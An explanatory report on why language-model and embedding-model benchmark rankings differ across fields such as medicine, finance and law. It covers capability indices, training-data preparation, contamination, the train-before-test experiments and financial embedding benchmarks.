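expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

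C_m is the model's capability, its value on the index. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is its slope, which determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. If capability rises from 145 to 150, the expected score goes from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

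The formula allows the gap between two models to vary by benchmark, but not their order. It predicts that a model with a C of 150 will lead a model with a C of 145 by 10 points on WeirdML and by 24 on ARC-AGI. Because each model has only one value of C, the formula predicts the same leader on every other benchmark too. If the real order is different, the formula can only treat the difference as error.

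Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* relaxes this assumption by giving a model a separate value of C for a field. Epoch AI keeps the difficulty and slope of each benchmark from the general index, then estimates C again from the model's scores in that field alone. With a single benchmark and a score of p, this would amount to solving the formula for C:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

A model that scored 72% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21 would have a C of 145.4 + 0.94/0.21, or about 149.9. In practice there are at least two benchmarks, and they rarely give exactly the same C. Epoch AI therefore chooses the value that minimises the squared differences between expected and observed scores, plus a small term that discourages extreme values.

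A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160. A rival with a general index of 165 and a mathematics index of 162 may still be the better choice for mathematics. A buyer should compare the two mathematics indices and their 90% intervals, which may be wide when a model has results from only two or three tests in the field. The indices can't be used to tell whether models have improved faster in mathematics than in other fields, because the method scales every field to the general index.

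Epoch AI publishes these indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but not for medicine, finance or law. It had to add 34 benchmarks for cybersecurity because the general index included almost none in that field. Someone could build a medical index the same way, given enough benchmarks and enough models tested on them. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a highly specialised model can have a low general index even if it is very capable in its own field. Such a model may be easy to overlook without an index for that field.

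### Choosing between two close models

Model rankings on public benchmarks may match one another more closely than they match rankings on a buyer's own task. *The Fault in Our LLM Leaderboards* (Jandaghi and Ahrabian, 2025) compared rankings on common leaderboards with rankings on new tasks. The correlations were moderate at best and often below 0.5, well short of the 0.79 that Zhu found among benchmarks on one leaderboard. One possible reason is that developers optimise their models for well-known tests, which Epoch AI acknowledges also affects its index. Noisy tasks or closely matched models could also have lowered the correlations. Until someone separates these explanations, a buyer should not assume that a leaderboard will predict performance on a new task as well as it predicts performance on another public benchmark.

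Even if it did, it would help little in comparing models with similar scores. Zhu's average of eleven benchmarks predicted the hidden economic scores with a typical error of 0.474 standard deviations, measured across the 96 configurations. If the errors for two models are independent and normally distributed, the typical error in the predicted gap between them is 0.474 × √2, or about 0.67. The table uses this to estimate how often the model with the higher predicted score actually scores higher. It also shows the result for three factors, which had a typical error of 0.433.

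| Predicted lead, in standard deviations | Correct choice using the average | Correct choice using three factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 79% |
| 1 | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | over 99% | over 99% |

These calculations are new and approximate, and closely related models probably have similar errors, which would make choosing between them somewhat easier. But they show that a dominant general factor lets a buyer safely drop a model that is two standard deviations behind, and usually one that is one standard deviation behind. When the predicted lead is only 0.1 standard deviations, the choice is little better than chance, and the extra factors make almost no difference.

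The choice between language models is often close. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Chughtai and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 comparisons, covering 52 models, in which people chose between two models' answers. The top 50 models in the overall ranking were statistically indistinguishable.

The general factor can account for most of the variation across all models and still not help in choosing between two of them. If both have the same general ability, any difference between them in medicine must come from something else (an extreme case of restriction of range). Maimon and colleagues describe two models with almost identical ratings from human voters, 1322 and 1316, but clearly different strengths across the eight factors.

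A buyer choosing between two models with equal general ability needs evidence from the field itself, and another multiple-choice exam may not provide it. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that an exam in clinical knowledge or law would mostly measure that same general ability. A test that resembles the actual work, with the same kinds of documents and answers, is more likely to show a difference between them.

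## Unequal preparation: how training data changes the ranking

Two models with the same general ability can score differently on a medical test if their training prepared them differently for it. One may have seen more medical text, more questions of the kind the test uses, or even the test questions themselves, which is called contamination. Because a model can be well prepared for one test and badly prepared for another, unequal preparation can cause a rank shift, where the order of the models changes between tests.

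### From training mix to score

Developers often choose training text with benchmarks in mind. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) does so explicitly. It measures how similar a sample of documents is to benchmark questions, trains a simple classifier to recognise the most similar ones, and applies the classifier to the whole collection, by default keeping only the top-scoring 10% of the text. Models trained on the selected text did better on the benchmarks.

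Commercial and open developers do something similar. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, describes a training stage of 100 billion tokens designed to improve coding, mathematics and general-knowledge question answering. The developers deliberately included instruction data, which pairs requests with suitable responses. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixes by testing alternatives on benchmarks, and that the developer of StableLM 2 rewrote some of its training text to look more like question answering.

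Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task, and they consider it legitimate, unlike training on the test questions. But it makes scores harder to compare. A developer that chooses training data to suit general-knowledge quizzes will probably score higher on them than an equally capable rival that doesn't, and the advantage may not carry over to summarising patient records.

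### Rare facts

A model is more likely to know a fact that appears often in its training text. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured this by counting the training documents relevant to each trivia question. For the question of which city Dante was born in, these were the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest model tested, BLOOM-176B, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

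Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues also ran an experiment. They picked trivia questions with different numbers of relevant documents, deleted those documents from a training collection, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on what was left. On questions that had lost many documents, it did much worse than a model trained on the full collection. The new model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain a small part of the drop, but the experiment is good evidence that the documents themselves matter.

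Many facts that are common in specialised work are rare on the web. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) tested whether models could expand the shorthand in hospital notes. Models were more accurate on abbreviations that appeared more often with their meaning in the training text (rho 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the model). An abbreviation's frequency in hospital notes correlated only weakly with its frequency in Dolma, a public training collection (rho 0.15). For example, "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable", occurs 10,766 times in one hospital's discharge notes, but only about 12 documents in Dolma use it in that sense. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it wrong.

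A similar pattern appears in finance. Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, asked models about 197,000 annual revenue figures for companies listed in the United States, and accepted answers within 10% of the true figure. Llama-3-70B was right about 2017 revenue for 54.17% of companies, but about 1995 revenue for only 6.32%. When a company's market value was ten times higher, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times higher for GPT-4o and 3.6 times higher for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Measured in odds, the gap between the two models was wider for small companies than for large ones, an interaction between model and company size within a single field.

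Rare facts explain a drop in all models' scores more easily than a change in their ranking. If a fact is rare in every model's training text, all the models will tend to miss it, and their order need not change. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training collections and found that the number of relevant documents per question correlated between collections at 0.87 to 0.97, so mostly the same facts were rare in all of them. Larger models also learn more rare facts, which would tend to preserve a ranking that already favours them.

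The order is more likely to change when one developer has text that the others lack. MeLLaMA 13B, a medical model whose training included hospital notes, scored 84% on a set of 100 abbreviations that Jia and colleagues compiled. The general model LLaMA 3.3 70B, more than five times as large, scored 83%. The test suits MeLLaMA, because the test and the model's training data both drew on the same database of hospital notes. The five collections that Kandpal and colleagues compared were all public, and commercial developers with licensed or private text may differ more from one another.

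An average score can hide such differences. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of research on rare knowledge, argues that current evaluation practices obscure models' failures in this area. Two models could get the same score on a medical exam that mostly covers common conditions, even if one is far more accurate on rare ones.

### Practice on the test format

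A model partway through training could pass one test of its knowledge and fail another because the tests require it to use facts in different forms. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when the ability to retrieve facts emerged during training. It emerged after 70,000 training steps for sentence completion, 99,000 for multiple-choice questions, and 868,000 for negated multiple-choice questions.

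Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much practice with a format can affect comparisons between models. They tested 56 base models, which are models that have not had the extra training that turns them into chat assistants, and fitted the equation

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, and C is the computing power used in training, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches the threshold c, then rises at rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers began to report practices such as adding instruction data, and 0 for older models. So θ is the lead of the newer models over older ones with the same computing power.

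Newer models led older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning. The researchers then fine-tuned every model (trained it further) on the same practice material, which for MMLU was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. The lead fell to 0.5 points on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained much more from this training, which suggests that the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

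Another experiment changed only the question format. It used ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Researchers usually score these tests by calculating the probability a model assigns to the text of each possible answer and taking the most likely, without showing the model a list of options. Scored this way, newer and older models differed by no more than 1.2 points. When the researchers listed the options and had the models choose one, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Removing the list of options from MMLU all but eliminated the newer models' lead there.

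Practice also affected comparisons between model families. On MMLU and GSM8K, Qwen 1.5 seemed clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia for the computing power used, and Pythia did no better than chance. After the same fine-tuning, all three families followed similar trends, so Qwen's lead was not due to superior knowledge. Qwen's developer had included instruction data in its training text, while Pythia's training text probably contained little that resembled the tests.

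### Contamination

Contamination, where test questions enter the training data, can raise a model's score on one benchmark without making it better at the work being tested. If it affects a public medical exam but not a finance test, the model will move up only in the medical ranking. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews research on how contamination happens. Test questions can enter the training data directly, as paraphrases that a search for matching text will miss, or through other datasets built from the benchmark.

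The effect can carry over to other models built on the first one. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained on the public test puzzles of the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, including the answers. The paper points out that testing on those puzzles is now meaningless for that model and all models derived from it, and the developers used a hidden set of puzzles to measure progress. Developers who build on someone else's model may not know what data it was trained on.

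Developers can look for overlap between training and test data because they have the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Outsiders usually cannot do this. *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which urges developers to report such overlap, found that most models have no public figures on it. Jia and colleagues searched two public training collections for ten sentences from an older dataset of medical abbreviations and found no matches. They still left Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of that test because they could not rule out contamination.

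A model cannot have trained on a test that did not yet exist, so checking release dates partly solves the problem. *Task Contamination* (2023) did this for 12 models, separating datasets released before 2021 from later ones. Buyers can also favour tests newer than the models, although new tests may differ from old ones in difficulty as well.

Contamination is probably not the main reason for the newer models' lead in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. If those models had memorised the questions in ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, they should have led in the usual format too, but they led only when the options were listed. Individual models may still be contaminated, and fine-tuning every model on the same material would not necessarily erase answers that some had memorised.

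### The train-before-test experiment

If rankings diverge because some models have had more training on a task than others, giving every model the same training should bring the rankings closer together. Guanhua Zhang, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Moritz Hardt tested this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They ranked 61 open models from six families on 24 benchmarks, first as released (direct evaluation) and then after giving every model the same training on each task (train-before-test). The models had up to 14 billion parameters and ranged from the old GPT-2 to Qwen2.5.

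For each benchmark, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of every model on up to 50,000 of the benchmark's own training examples, which did not include the test questions. They went through the examples five times at each of three learning rates, which control how much the model changes at each step, and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set. With 61 models and 24 benchmarks, this produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. The researchers then ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated Kendall's tau for all 276 pairs of benchmarks.

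Average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and tau increased for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. This means that two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before the training and 88% after it. The biggest change was for NQ-Open, a test of factual questions without answer options, whose average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. The first principal component, which is closely related to the general factor, explained 70% of the variance in scores before the training and 86% after it.

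Noise from short tests does not explain the low initial agreement. Among the ten benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions, tau was 0.51 before fine-tuning and 0.80 after it. To check whether fine-tuning created the agreement by making the models more alike, the researchers ranked the models before fine-tuning by how well they predicted ordinary text from 2025, which was too recent to be in their training data. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (average tau 0.78), so the shared order was largely present before fine-tuning. The agreement was weaker for instruction-tuned models (0.51), perhaps because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

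### What the medical rankings had in common with others

The researchers also grouped the benchmarks into six categories and averaged tau within and between them. The table shows how closely rankings on the two medical benchmarks, MedMCQA and HeadQA, agreed with rankings in each category. The last two columns show how closely rankings on benchmarks in the same category agreed.

| Category | With medical tests, as released | With medical tests, after equal training | Within the category, as released | Within the category, after equal training |
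|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Question answering | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Physics, biology and chemistry | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

There is no sign that sharing a subject brought the tests' rankings closer together. With the models as released, the two medical tests agreed with each other at 0.62 and with commonsense tests at 0.65. If subject matter were the main influence on the rankings, the medical tests should have agreed better with each other than with tests on other subjects. The difference of 0.03 means little, however, because the 0.62 comes from a single pair of benchmarks.

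The medical tests agreed least with the language-understanding tests (0.41), which involve tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether two questions mean the same thing. The type of task probably explains the low figure better than the everyday subject matter does, because the commonsense tests are also about everyday subjects but agreed more with the medical tests. The language-understanding tests agreed even less with the science tests (0.33) and question-answering tests (0.37), which have no medical focus.

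Equal training raised the agreement between medicine and language understanding from 0.41 to 0.72, although the subjects of the test questions did not change. This agreement had been 0.21 below the agreement between the two medical tests, and the training reduced that gap to 0.08. Most of the original gap therefore seems to have come from differences in how well the models were prepared for the tasks.

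Individual benchmarks show the same thing. When the models were tested as released, their ranking on HeadQA agreed much better with their ranking on the science test ARC-Challenge (0.83) than with that on MedMCQA (0.62), while the MedMCQA ranking agreed better with CommonsenseQA (0.69) than with HeadQA. For each medical test, then, one of these non-medical tests predicted the ranking better than the other medical test did, though for MedMCQA the advantage was small. Question format might be responsible, but the researchers did not separate the results by format.

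Fine-tuning on medical questions provides both practice with the task and new facts, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. The earlier MMLU result supports practice as the explanation, because its training questions came from other tests. Even after equal training, not every field was interchangeable. The two mathematics tests agreed with each other at 0.84 but with other categories at only 0.66 to 0.77, which fits the separate strength in quantitative work that Xie and colleagues' results suggested. For medicine, the corresponding figures were 0.80 and 0.72 to 0.81, so any separate medical ability was harder to detect.

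### Equal preparation on clinical cases

Most of the 24 benchmarks were multiple-choice, and many specialised tasks have no training set. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) adapts train-before-test to such cases. The model first trains on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then answers each test question many times and is rewarded for matching its own most common answer, so this second stage needs no correct answers. On two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, the method raised the correlation between model rankings from 0.58 to 0.91.

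Wang and Heckel also applied it to hospital cases that require a diagnosis from the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and imaging reports. The accuracy of MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%, while Gemma-3-1B's rose from 21.9%, worse than guessing, to 42.3%. Because the gains were unequal, comparisons between some models changed. The training added no medical text beyond the cases themselves, so the low initial scores were partly due to unfamiliarity with the task.

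However, part of the gain may be specific to this benchmark. It covers so few conditions that answering "appendicitis" every time would score about 25%, and a model trained on the test cases could learn which diagnoses are likely. Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training on half of a mathematics test and testing on the other half, and found almost no difference, but they did not report the same check for the hospital cases.

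### How far the findings apply to buyers

The train-before-test results come from small open models, the newest from 2024. The 24 benchmarks include two on medicine and none on finance or law. The researchers left out MedQA, another medical exam, and four other benchmarks because, on each, more than a fifth of the models did not improve after fine-tuning. The remaining benchmarks may therefore be the ones on which equal training works best. Only two of the 24 require the model to write an answer, so the results are a weak guide to tasks such as drafting a credit memo or a discharge summary.

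The agreement also depends heavily on differences in model size, so it is expected to fall when the models compared are similar in size. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, average tau was 0.19 as released and 0.28 after equal training. Even after equal training, two benchmarks agreed on the better of two such models only about 64% of the time, compared with 88% across all 61 models. A buyer choosing between models of similar size can therefore expect less agreement than the full set shows.

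Giving every model the same training before testing is not entirely neutral either. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Time is another obstacle. On GSM8K, they found that conventional train-before-test took 32 times as long as direct evaluation, and their own method took 6.6 times as long.

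The case for using train-before-test depends on whether the buyer will fine-tune the model. A hospital that plans to fine-tune an open model on its own records needs to know how well each candidate will perform after that training, and a ranking of the models as released may put the wrong one first. A bank that buys access to a closed model usually gets it as released, and some providers make fine-tuning difficult or impossible. If the model handles loan documents badly because it has had too little training on them, the bank will still have to correct the errors, so direct evaluation on the bank's own task remains the relevant measure.

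Such a buyer can still prepare a model to some extent by putting worked examples in the prompt. In the train-before-test study, five examples raised average tau from 0.52 to 0.61 without fine-tuning. If the bank plans to use examples in daily work, it should give the same ones to every model during the trial, because a model that does badly without them may do well with them.

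## Specialised vocabulary and documents: evidence from financial text

Equal training removes much of the disagreement between rankings, but specialised text can itself be difficult for models. Financial documents use familiar words in unfamiliar senses and are full of rare terms, long sentences, tables and standard legal wording. Embedding models are especially exposed to these problems because, once a model has turned a text into numbers, the search software compares only those numbers. These difficulties change the ranking only if some models handle them much better than others.

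### Special senses and split words

Developers typically train an embedding model on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and the passage that answers it, so that the model gives them similar vectors. If most of the pairs come from general text, the everyday sense of a word will tend to influence the model more than its technical sense. Tang and Yang give the example of "liability", which they describe as negative in finance but neutral elsewhere. They cite no evidence for this, and the example is debatable, since liabilities are a routine heading on every balance sheet. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) gives a clearer example, which is that "tears" in a medical note can mean ruptures in a muscle. With a model trained mostly on general text, a search for "tears" might return passages about crying, especially if the query has no other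 words to settle the meaning.

Rare terms cause a different problem. Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, usually keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into pieces. According to *KL3M Tokenizers* (2025), "EBITDA", a standard measure of company earnings, is one token in a tokenizer built for law and finance but three to five in others. Specialised terms took an average of 3.65 tokens with that tokenizer, 4.85 with GPT-4o's and 6.00 with Llama 3's. In a Turkish example from *HUKUKBERT* (2026), a general tokenizer splits the name of a type of appeal-court decision into seven pieces, while a legal one splits it into three.

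A tokenizer may split a specialised term such as "EBITDA" into pieces that mean little on their own, so the model has to learn what they mean in combination. If the term was rare in its training text, the model might represent it as similar to unrelated terms that share a fragment. But a high token count does not prove that a model misunderstands a term. *Specialised or Generic?* (2025) compared tokenizers for models that write radiology reports. Tokenizers trained on medical text gave better results when the models had no earlier training, but models with general tokenizers sometimes came close when they had been trained beforehand. Fragmentation is therefore probably a bigger handicap for a model trained on little text from the field.

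### Long sentences, tables and boilerplate

A loan agreement might forbid the borrower to sell assets "unless" a long list of conditions applies. The exception can reverse the meaning for a particular sale, but it is a small part of the sentence. Because the embedding compresses the whole sentence into one list of numbers, two clauses with opposite consequences may end up close together. Dependency distance, the number of positions between grammatically linked words, is one measure of this kind of complexity. Tang and Yang found an average of 2.85 in their financial texts and 2.49 in general ones.

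A number in a table is meaningless without its row and column headings. Search systems usually split long documents into passages, and if a split separates a number from its headings, the passage's embedding cannot show whether the number refers to revenue or debt, or to which year.

Boilerplate, the standard wording that companies repeat from one document to the next, makes different documents look alike. Annual reports, for example, often warn that performance "is subject to various risks". If two reports share most of their wording, their embeddings will be similar even if one adds a sentence about a lawsuit that could bankrupt the company.

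These errors can spread to retrieval-augmented generation, in which an embedding model finds the passages closest to a question and a language model uses them to write the answer. Butler, Butler and Malec (2025) warn in *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* that poor embeddings produce poor search results, which lead to worse answers and more invented content. If the search returns last year's accounts, the language model may give a fluent answer with the wrong year's revenue.

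A hypothetical example shows how much the search can matter. Suppose the search finds the right passage for 80% of questions, and the language model answers correctly 95% of the time with that passage and 10% of the time without it. Overall accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 78%. A language model that was right 99% of the time with the correct passage would raise this to about 81%. Improving the search to 90% with the original language model would raise overall accuracy to 86.5%.

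### The drop from general to financial text

Tang and Yang's financial benchmark, FinMTEB, is modelled on MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls MTEB the de facto reference leaderboard for embedding models. FinMTEB has 64 datasets, 35 in English and 29 in Chinese, and covers seven tasks:

- **Retrieval:** finding the passage that answers a question, or the definition of a financial term.
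- **Reranking:** putting search results in order of relevance.
- **Classification:** labelling texts, for example by whether a news item is positive or negative.
- **Clustering:** grouping similar texts, such as consumer complaints.
- **Pair classification:** deciding whether two texts, such as headlines, belong together.
- **Semantic textual similarity:** judging how close two texts are in meaning.
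- **Summarisation:** matching summaries to the documents they summarise.

All seven models scored lower on FinMTEB than on MTEB. The drops ranged from 0.90 points for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to 8.58 for bge-en-icl, with an average of 4.40.

The exact size of the drops depends on how the scores are averaged. The finance average weights all seven tasks equally, although the English part has ten retrieval datasets and only two for textual similarity. This weighting affects the average because most models score above 0.97 on reranking and below 0.45 on similarity. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) notes that MTEB results can be averaged either by dataset or by task type. Tang and Yang took the general scores from the public leaderboard. If those scores weighted each dataset equally, part of the drop reflects a different mix of tasks.

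### Four controls for difficulty

Financial datasets might simply be harder, whatever their subject. Tang and Yang therefore measured difficulty in four ways:

- **Error rate:** how often GPT-4o mini, a general language model, gets the dataset's examples wrong when they are recast as questions.
- **Readability:** the Gunning Fog Index, which is 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of complex words) and estimates the years of schooling a reader needs.
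- **Information entropy:** −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each token's share of the text. It is higher when the vocabulary is more varied and less predictable.
- **Dependency distance:** the average distance between grammatically linked words.

Finance scores were lower within every band of similar difficulty. When datasets were grouped by readability, finance scores averaged about 0.5 in the low band, 0.6 in the medium band and 0.3 in the high band, so harder text did not always mean lower scores. The bands did not match datasets by task, so the financial datasets in a band could have a lower average simply because they included more of the low-scoring similarity tests.

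Tang and Yang then fitted a line for each benchmark, score = intercept + slope × difficulty.

| Difficulty measure | General intercept | Finance intercept | General slope | Finance slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.6619 | 0.6097 | −0.2193 | −0.4637 |
| Readability | 0.8739 | 0.6976 | −0.0278 | −0.0202 |
| Information entropy | 0.5905 | 0.4766 | 0.0168 | −0.0092 |
| Dependency distance | 1.2341 | 0.9357 | −0.2703 | −0.1810 |

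The paper cites the lower finance intercepts as evidence of a gap at equal difficulty. But an intercept is the predicted score at zero difficulty, which no real text has. The paper also describes scaling scores and difficulty to run from 0 to 1, but the intercept for dependency distance is 1.2341, above the maximum score, so the description cannot be right for that measure. The original units fit this intercept better.

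In those units, the lines predict a score of 0.56 for general text, which has an average dependency distance of 2.49, and 0.42 for financial text, which has an average of 2.85. The gap is 0.14. It would be about 0.08 if both texts had a distance of 2.49, and about 0.04 if both had a distance of 2.85, so sentence structure might account for roughly half to two-thirds of the gap. The predicted gap disappears at a distance of 3.34. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that the intercepts exaggerate the difference.

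The paper also claims that difficulty hurts scores more in finance than in general text. The slopes support this for error rate, but scores on general text fall faster for readability and dependency distance.

The controls still support the main finding. The error-rate test is particularly persuasive. GPT-4o mini probably makes more errors when a question needs financial knowledge, so matching datasets on its error rate should remove part of the effect of finance itself, yet there was still a gap. But the researchers tested the four measures separately, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain if they controlled for all four at once.

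### The missing interaction

Tang and Yang used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among possible sources, to separate the effect of the model from that of the field. They drew 500 random samples of 50 examples for each combination of model and benchmark, giving about 7,000 scores per task. The field had a significant effect on every task. In their 2025 paper, they take this as support for specialised benchmarks, but a large average effect of field shows only a level shift. A rank shift requires an interaction between model and field.

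The full results table, in an appendix, has rows for model, field and unexplained variation but none for the interaction between model and field, so any interaction is mixed in with the unexplained variation. The very small p-values are also weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers could have made them even smaller by drawing more samples from the same datasets.

For the average across tasks, the main text reports effect sizes of 1.00 for the field and 0.00 for the model, and concludes that the choice of model has little impact overall. The 0.00 appears to be a rounding error. The appendix reports an F-statistic of 1.34 for the model, which corresponds to an effect size of about 0.57, though the effect is not significant with so few averages.

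By contrast, in a new calculation from the published averages for the seven models, differences between models account for 71% of the variation in scores and the field accounts for 21%. The remaining 8% is interaction and noise, which cannot be separated because there is only one score for each model in each field. Some models change rank between fields, as the recalculated rank correlation also showed, but on average the choice of model affects scores more than the move to finance does.

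The relative effects of model and field vary by task. For retrieval, the effect size is 0.89 for the model and 0.31 for the field, so a company that needs to search documents has good reason to compare models carefully. For textual similarity, the main text reports 0.79 for the model and 0.11 for the field, but the appendix shows that these two figures are swapped.

### Why counting words beat every neural model

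The 2025 paper also tested bag-of-words, a very simple method that counts how often each word appears and ignores word order. Scores for financial textual similarity were rank correlations between the computed similarities and human ratings. Bag-of-words scored 0.4845, while the best neural model, Echo, scored 0.4380. The paper's text gives the highest neural score as 0.4342, but in the results table that is the score of Fin-E5, the researchers' own finance-adapted model.

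The two English datasets come from company annual reports, and at least one of them tests for subtle changes in meaning. If a company replaces one word in a ten-word sentence that has no repeated words, nine words still match, so the word-count similarity is 0.9. If it replaces three words, the similarity is 0.7. Neural embedding models learn to place sentences with the same general meaning close together, which is useful when a question and its answer use different words. But this can make a small edit to a standard sentence hard to detect, and in an annual report that edit may be the only new information.

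Tang and Yang also blame boilerplate and specialised terms. The boilerplate explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the repeated text. Specialised terms are a weaker explanation. Tang and Yang argue that these terms reduce the overlap between texts, but that should hurt word counting too. Word counting also has a limit, because replacing "increased" with "rose" lowers the similarity as much as replacing it with "decreased".

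The result is specific to the task. On financial retrieval, word counting scored only 0.2084, while the best neural model, voyage-3-large, scored 0.7463. The neural models also ranked very differently on the two tasks. For the 14 that Tang and Yang tested in 2025, a new calculation gives a rank correlation of only about 0.06 between similarity and retrieval scores. A company that chose a search model by its similarity score could therefore choose badly, even though both tasks use financial text.

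### Rankings in law, chemistry and medicine

The clearest comparison with a general ranking comes from law, where Butler and colleagues tested 21 embedding models on ten legal datasets in October 2025. Gemini Embedding, which ranked first on the general MTEB list, came seventh, and Voyage 3.5, which ranked 23rd on MTEB, came third. The two lists differ in length, and the MTEB ranking was multilingual, while the legal texts came mostly from English-speaking countries. Butler and colleagues also work for Isaacus, whose own model came first in the legal test.

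Their results by type of document show how much rankings can vary within law. The table gives each model's position among the 21.

| Model | All legal text | Court decisions | Contracts | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder (Isaacus) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Voyage 3.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini Embedding | 7 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Voyage Law 2 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 21 |

Voyage Law 2, a model built for legal search, ranked fourth of 21 models on court decisions and last on regulation. The rank correlation between the two kinds of text is 0.66 across all the models, and Voyage Law 2 alone accounts for over half of the shortfall from 1. The other models' rankings were therefore much more consistent between the two.

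*Mecellem Models* (2026), a Turkish study, found less change between general and legal tests. The same three models led on both, though in a different order, and their legal scores were within 1.19 points of each other. A buyer who drew up a shortlist from the general ranking would still have included the three models that scored best on the legal tests.

Two legal benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. *GreenLeaf Law Embed Tiny* (2026) reports that OpenAI's large embedding model led Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B by 0.9 points on MLEB but trailed it by 2.87 on the legal part of MTEB. Faulty labels may contribute, because a model can lose points for giving a low rank to an irrelevant passage that is labelled as relevant. Butler and colleagues inspected two datasets in the legal part of MTEB and found many queries paired with irrelevant passages, because an automated method had matched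 the facts of Indian court cases with whatever the lawyers cited.

A chemistry benchmark has the opposite problem. A model can lose points for finding a good passage. *ChEmbed* (Shiraee Kasmaee, Khodadad and colleagues, 2025) counted only one passage as correct for each query. When a chemist reviewed 50 searches, 32 had also returned at least one other strongly relevant passage.

In chemistry, too, specialised text is not always harder. *ChemTEB* (Shiraee Kasmaee, Khodadad and colleagues, 2024) tested 34 models, and scores were lower than on MTEB for pair classification but mostly higher for classification and retrieval. The classification texts came largely from Wikipedia and the retrieval questions from general question collections, so much of the material was ordinary prose about chemistry. But the best model scored 0.0062 out of 1 at matching molecules, written as strings of symbols,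 with their names, descriptions or formulas.

Model rankings also varied within chemistry. *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025) found that the best-performing model families differed partly between two chemistry search benchmarks, though nomic-embed-text-v1.5 was near the top of both.

The medical results are weaker evidence about rankings because the leading general models have such similar scores. Four of them scored between 70.1 and 72.6 on a medical question-answering search in *Med-gte-hybrid* (2025). In *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine* (2025), five general embedding models averaged between 0.490 and 0.525 across medical tasks. With gaps this small, a different choice of datasets could easily change the order.

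### Jargon inside a general and a medical model

Keng and Sun compared vocabulary in two models that write text, the general model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and UltraMedical, a version of it with further medical training. In one test, the models chose the definition of a term in a hospital note from five options, four of which defined other terms with similar meanings. The general model got 76.1% right and the medical one 74.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

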